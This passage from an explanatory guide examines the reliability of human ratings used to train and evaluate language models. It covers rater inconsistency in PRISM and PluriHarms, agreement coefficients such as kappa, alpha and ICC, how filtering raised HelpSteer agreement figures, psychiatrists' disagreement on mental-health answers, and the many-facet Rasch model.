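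The team looked for such responses in two datasets. In PRISM, people score models' answers during conversations, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. Most preference datasets can't support this analysis, because the same person rarely rates the same item twice. In PRISM, the team found 44 cases in which one person had given the same answer from the same model, to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. It sorted them into four types:

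| Type | What lies behind the ratings | Example | Scores from one rater | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A view that depends on what comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47, 1 | 4 |
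| Genuine but unsettled preference | A real view that is still forming | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 | 1 |

Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, fix the instrument or screen raters where they find artifacts, collect constructed preferences more carefully, and train on genuine preferences.

#### How common is the inconsistency?

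To estimate how widespread the problem is, the team went beyond exact repeats and paired prompts with similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the same rater's scores differed by at least 15 points. By that rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The paper also reports that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs. A check in the appendix found a rate close to that, 54.9%, in a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs. The PRISM rate could therefore be a fifth or more than half, depending on which pairs are counted.

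The threshold accounts for some of this. The team chose 15 points because that is about one standard deviation of a rater's score shifts. If the shifts followed a bell curve centered on zero, 32% of them would be at least that large.

Many of the differences may also be justified. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, only 65 had both the same prompt and the same answer. In nearly all the others, the rater had seen different answers to one prompt and may have had good reason to score them differently. The 673 pairs of PluriHarms ratings come from seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. In four of these, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. After allowing for this, they classed 78 of the 673 (11.6%) as strongly inconsistent.

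In each of the other three pairs, the two prompts make the same request in different words, to test whether wording alone changes a rating. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate the boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Across all raters, the first version averaged 79.6 and the second 64.7. In a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22.2% of raters shifted by more than 30 points, yet the averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3. Averaging over many people therefore removed the effect of wording for the software pair but not for the reactor pair. However, the judgment that the two reactor prompts ask for the same thing was made by a single researcher.

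The 44 exact repeats avoid that problem but can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the team selected them for being inconsistent. The team also didn't require the rest of the conversation to match, and a reply to "thank you" might deserve a different score after good advice than after bad. The classification also depends on interpretation, because the team called a case a non-attitude when it couldn't think of a plausible preference behind the scores. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, fell into this category, but content type was one of the sorting criteria.

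#### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that filtering out the less consistent raters in PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average, so filtering tends to make the verdicts stricter. To imitate a small project, the team repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote, with 50 as the dividing line. Drawing from the more consistent half instead of from all raters reversed 17 verdicts, and drawing from the less consistent half reversed 11. Close votes can flip whenever the sample is small, so a fair comparison would also need draws from a random half.

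The team grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy, and measured each rater's inconsistency as the variance of their scores within a theme divided by the variance across random sets of prompts that the same person had rated. This doesn't test whether raters would repeat their scores. In an invented example, one rater gives five privacy prompts 90, 95, 100, 95 and 90, and another gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The variances are 14 and 800. If random sets have a variance of 1,000 for both raters, the ratios are 0.014 and 0.8, and the second rater counts as far less consistent. But the second rater may simply think that the prompts differ in harm, and might give the same scores a week later. A strict rater who scores nearly everything in a theme close to 100 will look consistent, which could explain part of the 13-point gap. The 18.6% is good evidence that verdicts depend on who votes, but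 weak evidence that unstable ratings distorted them. The team leaves open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

#### Noise and inattention as explanations

Statisticians have models for noisy ratings, such as versions of the Bradley-Terry model that give each rater their own error rate. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that these models could account for much of the inconsistency, and that someone who picks answer A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on. But a rater who always picks the first answer shown would also choose A 75% of the time if A came first in three out of four comparisons. A model can distinguish these raters only if researchers varied and recorded the order, so the objection that models can handle the noise is also a reason to collect better data. Their other reply is that the inconsistency isn't random noise, since less consistent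 raters gave lower harm ratings. This is less convincing because it relies on the theme measure.

The team argues against inattention, a simpler explanation, by pointing out that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items, and that they vary with wording and content. But a rater can pass an attention check and then hurry through a greeting, and the researchers concede that they can't observe what raters were thinking. The cause matters because slower work or better pay might reduce inattention, but neither would give raters an opinion they don't have about a greeting like "Hi there!" Developers can't avoid the problem by recruiting a particular kind of person either, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences between raters.

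### Collecting ratings that later checks can use

A developer has to plan for these checks before collecting ratings. Most of this evidence depends on who rated what, how often and with what wording, so the developer can't recover it from the finished ratings.

The cheapest check to add is to show raters some items again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, preferably in a later session and with at least 20 other items in between. If five people each rate 2,000 items and each rating costs $0.50, repeating 5% adds 500 ratings and $250 to a $5,000 budget. This gives 100 repeats per rater, well above their minimum of 15 to 20. With only 20 repeats, a rater who gives the same answer 80% of the time could easily score between 60 and 95%, so the minimum can identify only very erratic raters.

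The team also suggests treating a change of one point on a five-category scale as consistent. That is lenient when ratings cluster near the top, because someone who picked at random among the three highest categories would count as consistent 78% of the time.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two answers were on a five-point scale and saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order. They gave exactly the same rating for overall similarity in 16 of 24 repeats. Either the delay or the new order could explain the eight ratings that changed. The raters also gave pairs of identical answers the top score in 46 of 48 judgments, which shows that they were reading the answers.

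Rewording a rating question tests whether ratings follow its meaning or its phrasing, provided the new version asks the same thing. "Does this response assist the user effectively?" can replace "Is this response helpful?", but changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" adds a second requirement. If each rater sees only one version, a difference in ratings could also come from differences between the groups of raters, so at least some raters should see both versions, on separate days.

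It also helps to ask about each attribute in several ways. HelpSteer has only one helpfulness rating per rater for each answer, so researchers can't tell from its data whether a surprising score comes from the answer or from the word "helpful". The extra items need as much care as the first. In the hallucination questionnaire, one statement is that false information was easy to recognize, and its paired statement is that the model presented it in a confident and misleading way. A user can consistently agree with both, because a false claim can be confident and still obvious. Users gave roughly consistent responses to this pair in 61.0% of evaluations, compared with 74.3% for logical coherence.

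Raters should also rate enough of the same answers to be compared with one another. If one person rates only model A's answers and another only model B's, a higher average for A could mean that its answers are better or that its rater is more lenient. Finding a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" also requires overlap, because that person would pass every repeat test.

Finally, raters need a way to say that they cannot judge. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the distribution of survey answers changes dramatically when people can choose "I don't know". In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters with no preference between two good answers still had to pick one. Harvey and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where the instructions don't contain enough information to decide, from impossibility, where the item being rated doesn't contain enough. Better instructions can fix only ambiguity.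 The wrong time in Singapore is a case of impossibility, because raters can't tell from the text alone whether the answer was dishonest. Raters who choose "cannot judge" should therefore be asked why, and that option should be separate from "about the same", which is a judgment.

Developers should report how often raters choose "uncertain", since dropping those items can make agreement look better. *PairPref* (2026) reports that, in a check of 400 test situations, five received an "uncertain" label from at least one annotator. It calculated agreement on the candidate answers from the remaining 395.

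## Calculating agreement and reading the result

The simplest measure of agreement is how often raters choose the same category. But raters who give nearly every answer the same rating will often match by chance, and a plain count treats ratings of 3 and 4 as the same disagreement as ratings of 0 and 4. Several coefficients correct for one or both problems. They can give very different figures for the same ratings, so readers need to know which coefficient a team used and which ratings went into it.

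### Two raters and a yes-or-no question

Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 answers is helpful. Here are two possible outcomes:

| | Mostly helpful answers | Evenly mixed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say helpful | 85 | 45 |
| Both say unhelpful | 5 | 45 |
| Only rater A says helpful | 5 | 5 |
| Only rater B says helpful | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
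| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

Percent agreement is the number of matching judgments divided by the total. Cohen's kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. With the mostly helpful answers, each rater says "helpful" 90% of the time. Two raters who chose "helpful" that often without reading the answers would both say "helpful" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and both say "unhelpful" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. The observed agreement is 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. With the evenly mixed answers, the observed agreement is also 90%, but the agreement expected by chance is 50%, so kappa is 0.80.

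The low kappa reflects a real weakness, which should worry a developer who wants raters to catch bad answers. Rater A called 10 answers in the mostly helpful set unhelpful, and rater B agreed on only 5 of them. But the low kappa doesn't show that these raters were less careful than the other pair, since both pairs disagreed on 10 answers out of 100. Kappa depends on the set of answers as well as the raters, and it tends to fall when the answers are nearly all alike. It is also less certain then, with a rough 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.77 for the mostly helpful set, compared with 0.68 to 0.92 for the mixed set.

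In an extreme example from *PairPref*, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, yet kappa was 0, because chance alone would produce that much agreement when one annotator always says yes and the other nearly always does. On another question, whether a user's preference applied to the situation, they agreed 99.25% of the time and kappa was 0.985, since both "yes" and "no" were common. On a third question they agreed every time, but kappa was undefined because its formula became zero divided by zero.

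Other coefficients define chance agreement differently. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that Randolph's kappa assumes raters who guess would choose every category equally often. With two categories, chance agreement is then always 50%, and both sets of 100 answers score 0.80. A developer could therefore report either 0.44 or 0.80 for the same mostly helpful answers without miscalculating. Publishing the four counts lets readers see where the raters agreed and disagreed.

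### Ordered categories and missing ratings

On a scale from 0 to 4, two raters who choose 3 and 4 are closer than two who choose 0 and 4. Weighted kappa takes this into account by giving each disagreement a penalty:

κ_w = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is the distance between the two ratings, so it is 1 for 3 against 4 and 4 for 0 against 4. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the distance, so the same pairs get penalties of 1 and 16. The HelpSteer papers use quadratic weights, which make small differences count for little compared with large ones.

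Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form, α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. *K-Alpha Calculator* describes how analysts count all the pairs of ratings given to the same item and then apply a distance that suits the scale, which may have unordered, ordered or evenly spaced categories. Alpha works with any number of raters, even if some of them don't rate every answer.

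Alpha calculates *D*ₑ from everyone's pooled ratings, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own frequencies. The difference matters when raters use different parts of the scale. If one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, kappa is 0 because, given their separate frequencies, we would expect them never to agree. Alpha is close to −1 because two ratings drawn from the pool would match about half the time, but the real pairs never do. So a negative alpha doesn't necessarily mean that raters rank answers in opposite orders.

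An alpha of 0 means agreement at the level of chance, although *Annotated tweet data of mixed Wolof-French for detecting obnoxious messages* describes it as total disagreement. The *PairPref* annotators who agreed on 199 of 200 pairs would have an alpha of exactly 0.

According to Elangovan and colleagues, Krippendorff's conditions for treating alpha as an indicator of reliability are that raters work independently from the same instructions, that they are interchangeable, and that nobody knows the correct answers. On a panel rating the eczema answer, doctors and members of the public would probably not be interchangeable.

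### Scores treated as numbers

Developers usually average ratings, which treats them as numbers, not just categories. The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits this use because it is calculated from variances. Suppose rater A rates four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale, and rater B rates the same answers 1, 2, 3 and 4. They never give an answer the same rating, but they agree completely on the order of the answers and the distances between them.

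In these ratings, the variance between answers is 1.67. The variance between raters, which comes from rater B's being one point stricter, is 0.5. Nothing is left over as error. Two versions of the ICC treat the rater variance differently:

- Consistency: answers / (answers + error) = 1.67 / 1.67 = 1
- Absolute agreement: answers / (answers + raters + error) = 1.67 / (1.67 + 0.5) = 0.77

The right version depends on how a developer will use the scores. If both raters score every answer and the developer only compares the answers, rater B's strictness affects all of them equally, and consistency is enough. Strictness changes the result if the developer releases only models whose answers average at least 3, or if rater A scores one model and rater B another. In those cases, the developer needs absolute agreement. *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine* uses absolute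 agreement for a single rater because it treats its experts as a sample from a larger population of raters.

A third version, the one-way ICC, suits designs where different people rate different answers, so analysts can't separate a rater's strictness from other error. For the two raters above, it is 0.74. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating all three versions. If the values are nearly equal, the raters show no systematic difference. If consistency is higher than absolute agreement, as it is here, some raters are stricter than others, and the one-way figure is misleading.

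The same eight ratings give the following results:

| Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.33 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, evenly spaced categories | 0.71 |
| One-way ICC | 0.74 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.77 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 |

### Averaging several raters

Each of these ICCs describes the reliability of a single rater's scores. Averaging several raters' scores cancels some of their individual error, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average. If one rater has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). The formula has the same form as the one for Cronbach's alpha, with raters in place of statements. A single-rater reliability of 0.50 becomes 0.75 with three raters and 0.91 with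 ten.

Averaging scores across raters can raise the ICC considerably. For a collection of emotional speech recordings, *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* reports an ICC of 0.751 for a single rater and 0.99 for the average. The higher figure applies only to scores averaged over the same number of raters. If a team measures reliability with ten raters and then assigns one rater to each answer, it should quote the single-rater figure.

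Averaging ratings from more people reduces individual error but not the biases the raters share. If the variance in each person's ratings has three parts, 1 from the helpfulness of the answers, 1 from a shared preference for long answers, and 2 from individual error, then the single-rater ICC is (1 + 1)/4, or 0.50, because the formula treats anything the raters have in common as signal, including a shared mistake. With ten raters, the error shrinks to 0.2 and reliability rises to 2/2.2, or 0.91, but helpfulness still accounts for only 1/2.2, or 45%, of the variance in the averages. Adding more raters could never raise that percentage above 50%.

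### Choosing a coefficient and describing it in words

The design of a rating project settles most of the choice:

| Design | Suitable coefficient | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, unordered categories | Cohen's kappa | Low when one category dominates |
| Two raters, ordered categories | Weighted kappa | Depends on the choice of weights |
| Three or more raters, unordered categories | Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha | Assumes interchangeable raters |
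| Many raters who each rate some of the answers | Krippendorff's alpha | Doesn't separate strictness from random error |
| Every rater scores every answer | Two-way ICC | Needs a label: single or average, consistency or absolute agreement |
| Different raters for each answer | One-way ICC | Counts strictness as error |

Fleiss' kappa, which also pools ratings to estimate chance agreement, extends kappa to more than two raters. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) describes it and Krippendorff's alpha as the most flexible options for unordered categories.

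Papers often replace the number with a word such as "substantial", but the words come from competing conventions. A coefficient of 0.65 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's bands for kappa (listed in *Diagnostic Performances of an Occupational Burnout Detection Method Designed for Healthcare Professionals*) and "moderate" on Koo and Li's bands for the ICC (listed in *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*). It is "good" on Cicchetti's bands for the ICC and "poor" by a common cutoff for alpha (both in *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*). Researchers also mix up the conventions. The team behind the Bangla recordings attributes Cicchetti's bands to Koo and Li, then calls its coefficient of 0.751 "good", although it is "excellent" on those bands.

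None of these bands accounts for the consequences of error. An ICC of 0.65 might be enough to compare two models over thousands of answers, where individual errors average out, but far too low to decide whether one answer about suicide is safe. The bands also don't account for how varied the answers are, although this variation alone moved kappa from "moderate" to "substantial" in the example with 90% agreement.

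### What raised agreement in HelpSteer2

The history of the HelpSteer2 dataset from 2024 shows how much the choice of ratings matters. Wang and colleagues published quadratic weighted kappa at three stages:

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
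| After dropping contested answers | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Raters were at least as close on coherence as on helpfulness, even though kappa for coherence was little more than half as high. Almost every answer was coherent, with an average rating of 3.64 out of 4, so the ratings varied little, which lowers kappa. Quadratic kappa is roughly 1 − *d*²/2*s*², where *d*² is the average squared difference between two raters and *s* is the standard deviation of their ratings. Putting the published standard deviations into this formula gives a squared difference of 0.67 for helpfulness and 0.48 for coherence. Those standard deviations probably describe averages of three ratings, and adjusting for that makes both differences about 0.78.

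The helpfulness figure rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after several changes. One was clearer guidance on questions such as whether to consider earlier turns of a conversation when rating coherence and how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. That guidance should also raise agreement on new answers. But the same stage also involved keeping only the three closest ratings and removing ratings by people whom the vendor considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others. Each rating also went through at least two human reviews. The published figures don't show how much each change contributed.

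The final rise, from 0.706 to 0.791, came from dropping answers on which the remaining helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points, not from any change in what raters did. As the table shows, this filtering raised agreement by about 0.08 for helpfulness and for correctness, which raters treat as almost the same thing, but by only 0.01 for complexity and verbosity, which weren't part of the filter.

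The two published filtering rules can't account for most of the discarded ratings. An average of 3.41 people rated each sample, which suggests that about a fifth of samples went to two additional raters. Applying the rules would mean dropping two of the five ratings on each of those samples and discarding the most contested tenth of all samples. That would remove about a fifth of all ratings, but the team and its vendor excluded roughly half. If the average counts everyone who rated a sample, most of the exclusions came from reviews and from the removal of raters, which the paper describes only briefly.

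#### Selection on its own

The later HelpSteer2-Preference data show the effect of selection more clearly, because Wang and colleagues calculated all the figures from choices they had already collected. The raters' reliability therefore stayed the same while the agreement figures rose. Quadratic kappa was 0.489 for the raw choices. Keeping the three most similar choices for each pair of answers and dropping the most contested pairs raised it to 0.843. Also excluding near-ties raised it to 0.878.

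Selection can even produce agreement from ratings that contain no information. Suppose five people each toss a coin to decide whether an answer is helpful. At least three coins must match, so a team that keeps the three closest ratings for each answer will always have perfect agreement. Kappa will be 1, because heads and tails are equally common, but a new group of coin-tossers would have a kappa of 0.

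Dropping contested answers has a milder effect. If three people choose at random from five categories, their ratings fall within 2 points of one another in 65 of the 125 possible combinations. Among those 65, quadratic kappa is 0.50. HelpSteer2's raters were clearly not guessing, and its last filter removed about a tenth of the samples rather than half, so the filter raised kappa by less.

Removing raters who often disagree with others can be reasonable, since some of them are careless, but low agreement doesn't distinguish a careless rater from a well-informed one. If three dermatologists in a group of thirty mark down an eczema answer that everyone else likes, they will have the lowest agreement in the group. Removing them would raise kappa but lose the raters most likely to have noticed a mistake. Attention checks are safer here because they don't depend on what other raters chose. *Memory-Aware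 Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of its 972 judgments, citing reasons that included failed attention checks and incomplete answer pairs.

#### Agreement on fresh answers

A kappa of 0.791 predicts agreement on new answers only if those answers and their ratings resemble the ones that passed the filters. A language model in use will also receive the kinds of prompts that the filters removed, which differ from the rest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined HelpSteer2's individual ratings, including samples missing from the published dataset, and found that raters favored different answers in 24% of pairs. In one of these pairs, the prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a type of database). One answer described the server and the other acted as one, and both are fair readings of the request.

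The researchers sorted a sample of these splits by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. In HelpSteer2, 44% involved the length of the answers, 32% their formatting, 24% errors and 22% an unclear prompt. They conclude that most of the disagreement comes from personal preferences rather than mistakes. The three authors who did the sorting had a kappa of 0.58, since assigning causes also takes judgment. Even so, a filter that drops contested answers would remove many unclear prompts and many cases where readers want different lengths, and both will come up again.

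Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.389 for all the HelpSteer2 ratings they used. They first converted the ratings into preferences by subtracting one answer's score from the other's, so this figure isn't an unfiltered version of 0.791. The closest published figure for unfiltered helpfulness ratings is the initial 0.465, which predates the clearer guidelines. Agreement on fresh answers under the final guidelines is probably between 0.465 and 0.791, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to say where.

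A developer can measure how much ordinary raters agree by setting aside a random sample of new answers, having them rate it, and calculating agreement before removing anything. If it wants to filter its training data, it can use one group's ratings to decide which answers to keep and another group's to measure agreement on those answers. The second group's agreement would still describe only the easier answers, but it would exclude the ratings that the team selected because they matched.

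### Agreement in newer preference datasets

The next dataset in the series, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), is much larger and more varied. Its comparisons came from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, including specialists in science, programming and languages other than English. Quadratic kappa was 0.890 across 40,476 pairs, which the team attributes to strict recruitment and to removing outlying ratings, contested pairs and raters who performed badly. This figure therefore also describes filtered ratings, and comparing it with the earlier dataset's raw 0.489 would greatly exaggerate the improvement.

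Even the team's own comparison with the earlier dataset may be uneven. It lists HelpSteer2-Preference at 0.878 with 9,125 pairs, but the earlier paper reports 0.878 only after excluding near-ties, which left 7,118 pairs. With near-ties included, the earlier figure was 0.843. That appears to be the fairer comparison, since the new analysis also includes near-ties.

Kappa can be lower when raters' choices are less spread out, even if the raters differ by the same amount. So the lower kappa for the multilingual comparisons (0.857, against 0.897 for the programming ones) doesn't show that their raters were further apart. The multilingual raters, who were managed by a different vendor, chose "slightly better" more often, so their choices were less spread out. Using the same approximation as for coherence, the average squared difference between two raters was 0.83 for the multilingual comparisons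 and 0.87 for the general ones, even though the general ones had the higher kappa. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendor for the other subsets may have trained its raters, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgments, which would raise kappa even if raters agreed no more often on which answer was better.

Some newer projects report much lower figures. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation but 0.348 for the arts, where the researchers expected judgments to be more subjective.

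The team calls 71.4% a practical upper bound for any model trained on these choices. That would be right if the experts were certain about 42.8% of pairs and chose at random on the rest. But two experts would also agree 71.4% of the time if each had an 82.7% chance of matching a shared preference on each pair. In that case, a model that knew the shared preference would match the majority of three experts 92% of the time. We can't tell from the agreement figure which case is true, but asking the same experts to judge some pairs again would help.

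*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label each turn of a conversation and found that all five agreed on about 25% of items. Full agreement becomes rarer as a group grows. If each rater independently gives the correct yes-or-no label 90% of the time, two raters agree on 82% of items but five agree on only 59%. Rates of full agreement are therefore comparable only between groups of the same size.

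### Psychiatrists rating advice on mental health

Careless or untrained raters are an obvious explanation for low agreement, but experts can disagree just as much. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers from four language models to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session to practice with the scales, the psychiatrists worked separately, without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated eight factors from 1 to 5:

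| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
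| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| Pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.147 |

These are absolute-agreement ICCs. The pooled value of 0.269 means that about 27% of the variance in one psychiatrist's ratings reflects differences between the things rated. It is higher than the average ICC for the eight factors, 0.21, possibly because pooling also counts differences between factors, such as one generally scoring high and another low.

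The average of the three psychiatrists' ratings has a reliability of 0.525, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts from the single-rater reliability of 0.269. By the same formula, it would take 11 psychiatrists to reach 0.80 overall and 42 to reach it for boundaries. Jafari and colleagues argue that larger panels wouldn't solve the problem, because the average would reflect a compromise view that no clinician holds.

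The paper's strongest evidence comes from the boundaries factor, which concerns whether an answer makes clear what an AI system can't do. One psychiatrist, expert C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Of the 170 answers that expert A gave a 4, expert C gave 163 a 2. In interviews, expert C explained that an answer had to remind the user explicitly that it came from an AI and not from a professional. Expert A was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The paper interprets the negative alpha to mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. This is true of their general scoring levels but not of how they ranked the answers, since the ICC for this factor is slightly positive. Statistical models can adjust for a strict rater, but they can't recover distinctions between answers when a rater gives nearly all of them the same score.

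The interviews also showed broader differences in the experts' priorities. Expert A looked first for anything that could directly hurt the user. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure. Expert C emphasized how much users' cultures and circumstances differ. Each expert had to imagine a reader, and the three could easily imagine different ones. The experts disagreed more about answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts (an average deviation of 0.60 points) than about answers on ADHD (0.46 points).

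Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects competing clinical philosophies rather than measurement error. The interviews match the ratings well for boundaries, but the case is weaker for the other factors. Nobody rated an answer twice, so the study can't show how much of the remaining variance comes from psychiatrists who would rate the same answer differently a week later. The paper also describes the harm scales inconsistently, saying in one place that 5 is the best score and in another that higher scores mean more harm. Expert C, who gave the highest scores on both harm scales, would be lenient under the first description and strict under the second.

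The researchers doubt that more training or discussion would help. They think longer sessions might only make experts conform, and that settling a dispute would require someone to give up a defensible position. Expert B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." The researchers recommend calculating reliability separately for each factor and recording which clinical approach each rater takes.

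But some of the disagreement over boundaries comes from asking two questions at once. The first is whether an answer tells the user that it comes from an AI, a factual question on which experts A and C could probably agree almost every time. The second is whether every answer should do so, a policy question that a developer has to decide before asking for ratings.

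## Checking that raters use the categories alike

Only interviews revealed that the psychiatrists who disagreed about boundaries were applying different standards. An agreement coefficient shows that ratings differ, but not whether one rater is stricter, avoids part of the scale or is rating something else. Each of these problems needs a different remedy. The coefficient also doesn't detect when two raters choose the same number but mean different things by it.

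### How one number comes to mean different things

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025) describes two common rater habits. A severe rater scores the same answers lower than other raters do, whatever their quality, so their 3 may mean the same as a lenient rater's 4. A rater with centrality keeps to the middle of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, they might use only 3, 4 and 5, so a 5 would be their highest praise.

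Raters can also interpret the rating question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Published instructions differ too. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) told raters to judge helpfulness by how directly and correctly an answer addresses the question and whether it gives useful information. *VIBE-Bench* (2026), which covers answers to people in distress, gives its top helpfulness score only to answers that combine emotional validation with easy-to-follow guidance. A correct but cold answer could fully satisfy the 2025 instructions and still miss the top score in VIBE-Bench.

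In an invented example, three raters judge three answers to the eczema question on HelpSteer's scale from 0 to 4:

| Answer | Rater who looks for information | Rater who looks for support | Rater who looks for steps to take | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains what causes eczema | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2.33 |
| Reassures the user | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Sets out a daily routine | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.67 |

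All three raters could pass every repeat test by repeating their own ratings a week later, because such a test compares raters only with themselves. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026), a single annotator rated 160 pairs and unknowingly saw eight of them twice. The paper notes that these repeats can't show agreement between people.

Checking whether some raters are stricter than others wouldn't reveal the problem either, because each of the three raters gives an average of 2.33. The daily routine has the highest average, but that average mixes three attributes. If the developer had hired only raters who look for information, they would have agreed with one another and ranked the explanation first.

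### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model separates the rater's contribution to a rating from the answer's. For each pair of neighboring categories, it gives the odds that a rater chooses the higher one:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

P_k is the probability of category k, P_(k−1) is the probability of the category below it, and the logarithm is natural. The four terms on the right are:

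- θ, the position of the answer on the attribute, which is higher for a more helpful answer
- δ, the difficulty of the item, since high scores may be harder to earn for correctness than for coherence
- α, the severity of the rater
- τ_k, the threshold for category k, which shows how hard it is to move up from the category below

All four are in logits, the unit of log-odds. A total of x logits corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) that the rater picks the higher of the two categories.

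Suppose an answer is at 1 logit and the item and threshold are both at 0. A lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 gives a total of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the probability of passing the category boundary is 0.82. A severe rater with a severity of +1 gives a total of 1 − 1 = 0, so the probability is 0.50.

A five-category scale has four such boundaries. If their thresholds are at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the same two raters would rate the same answer as follows:

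| Rater | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (−0.5) | 0% | 2% | 15% | 41% | 41% | 3.2 |
| Severe (+1) | 5% | 24% | 40% | 24% | 5% | 2.0 |

If the lenient rater scored only model A's answers and the severe rater only model B's, model A would lead by 1.2 points even if all the answers were equally helpful. The Rasch model can remove that gap, but only if it can estimate both raters' severity from answers they both rated, or through other raters whose answers overlap with theirs. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per answer, but warn that this isn't enough if nobody outside a group of raters scores any of that group's answers.

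Analysts can then compare answers by θ or convert θ back into a "fair average", the score an answer would get from a rater of average severity. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) calculates fair averages for essays by language learners. In the example, the average severity is 0.25, and the answer's fair average is 2.7.

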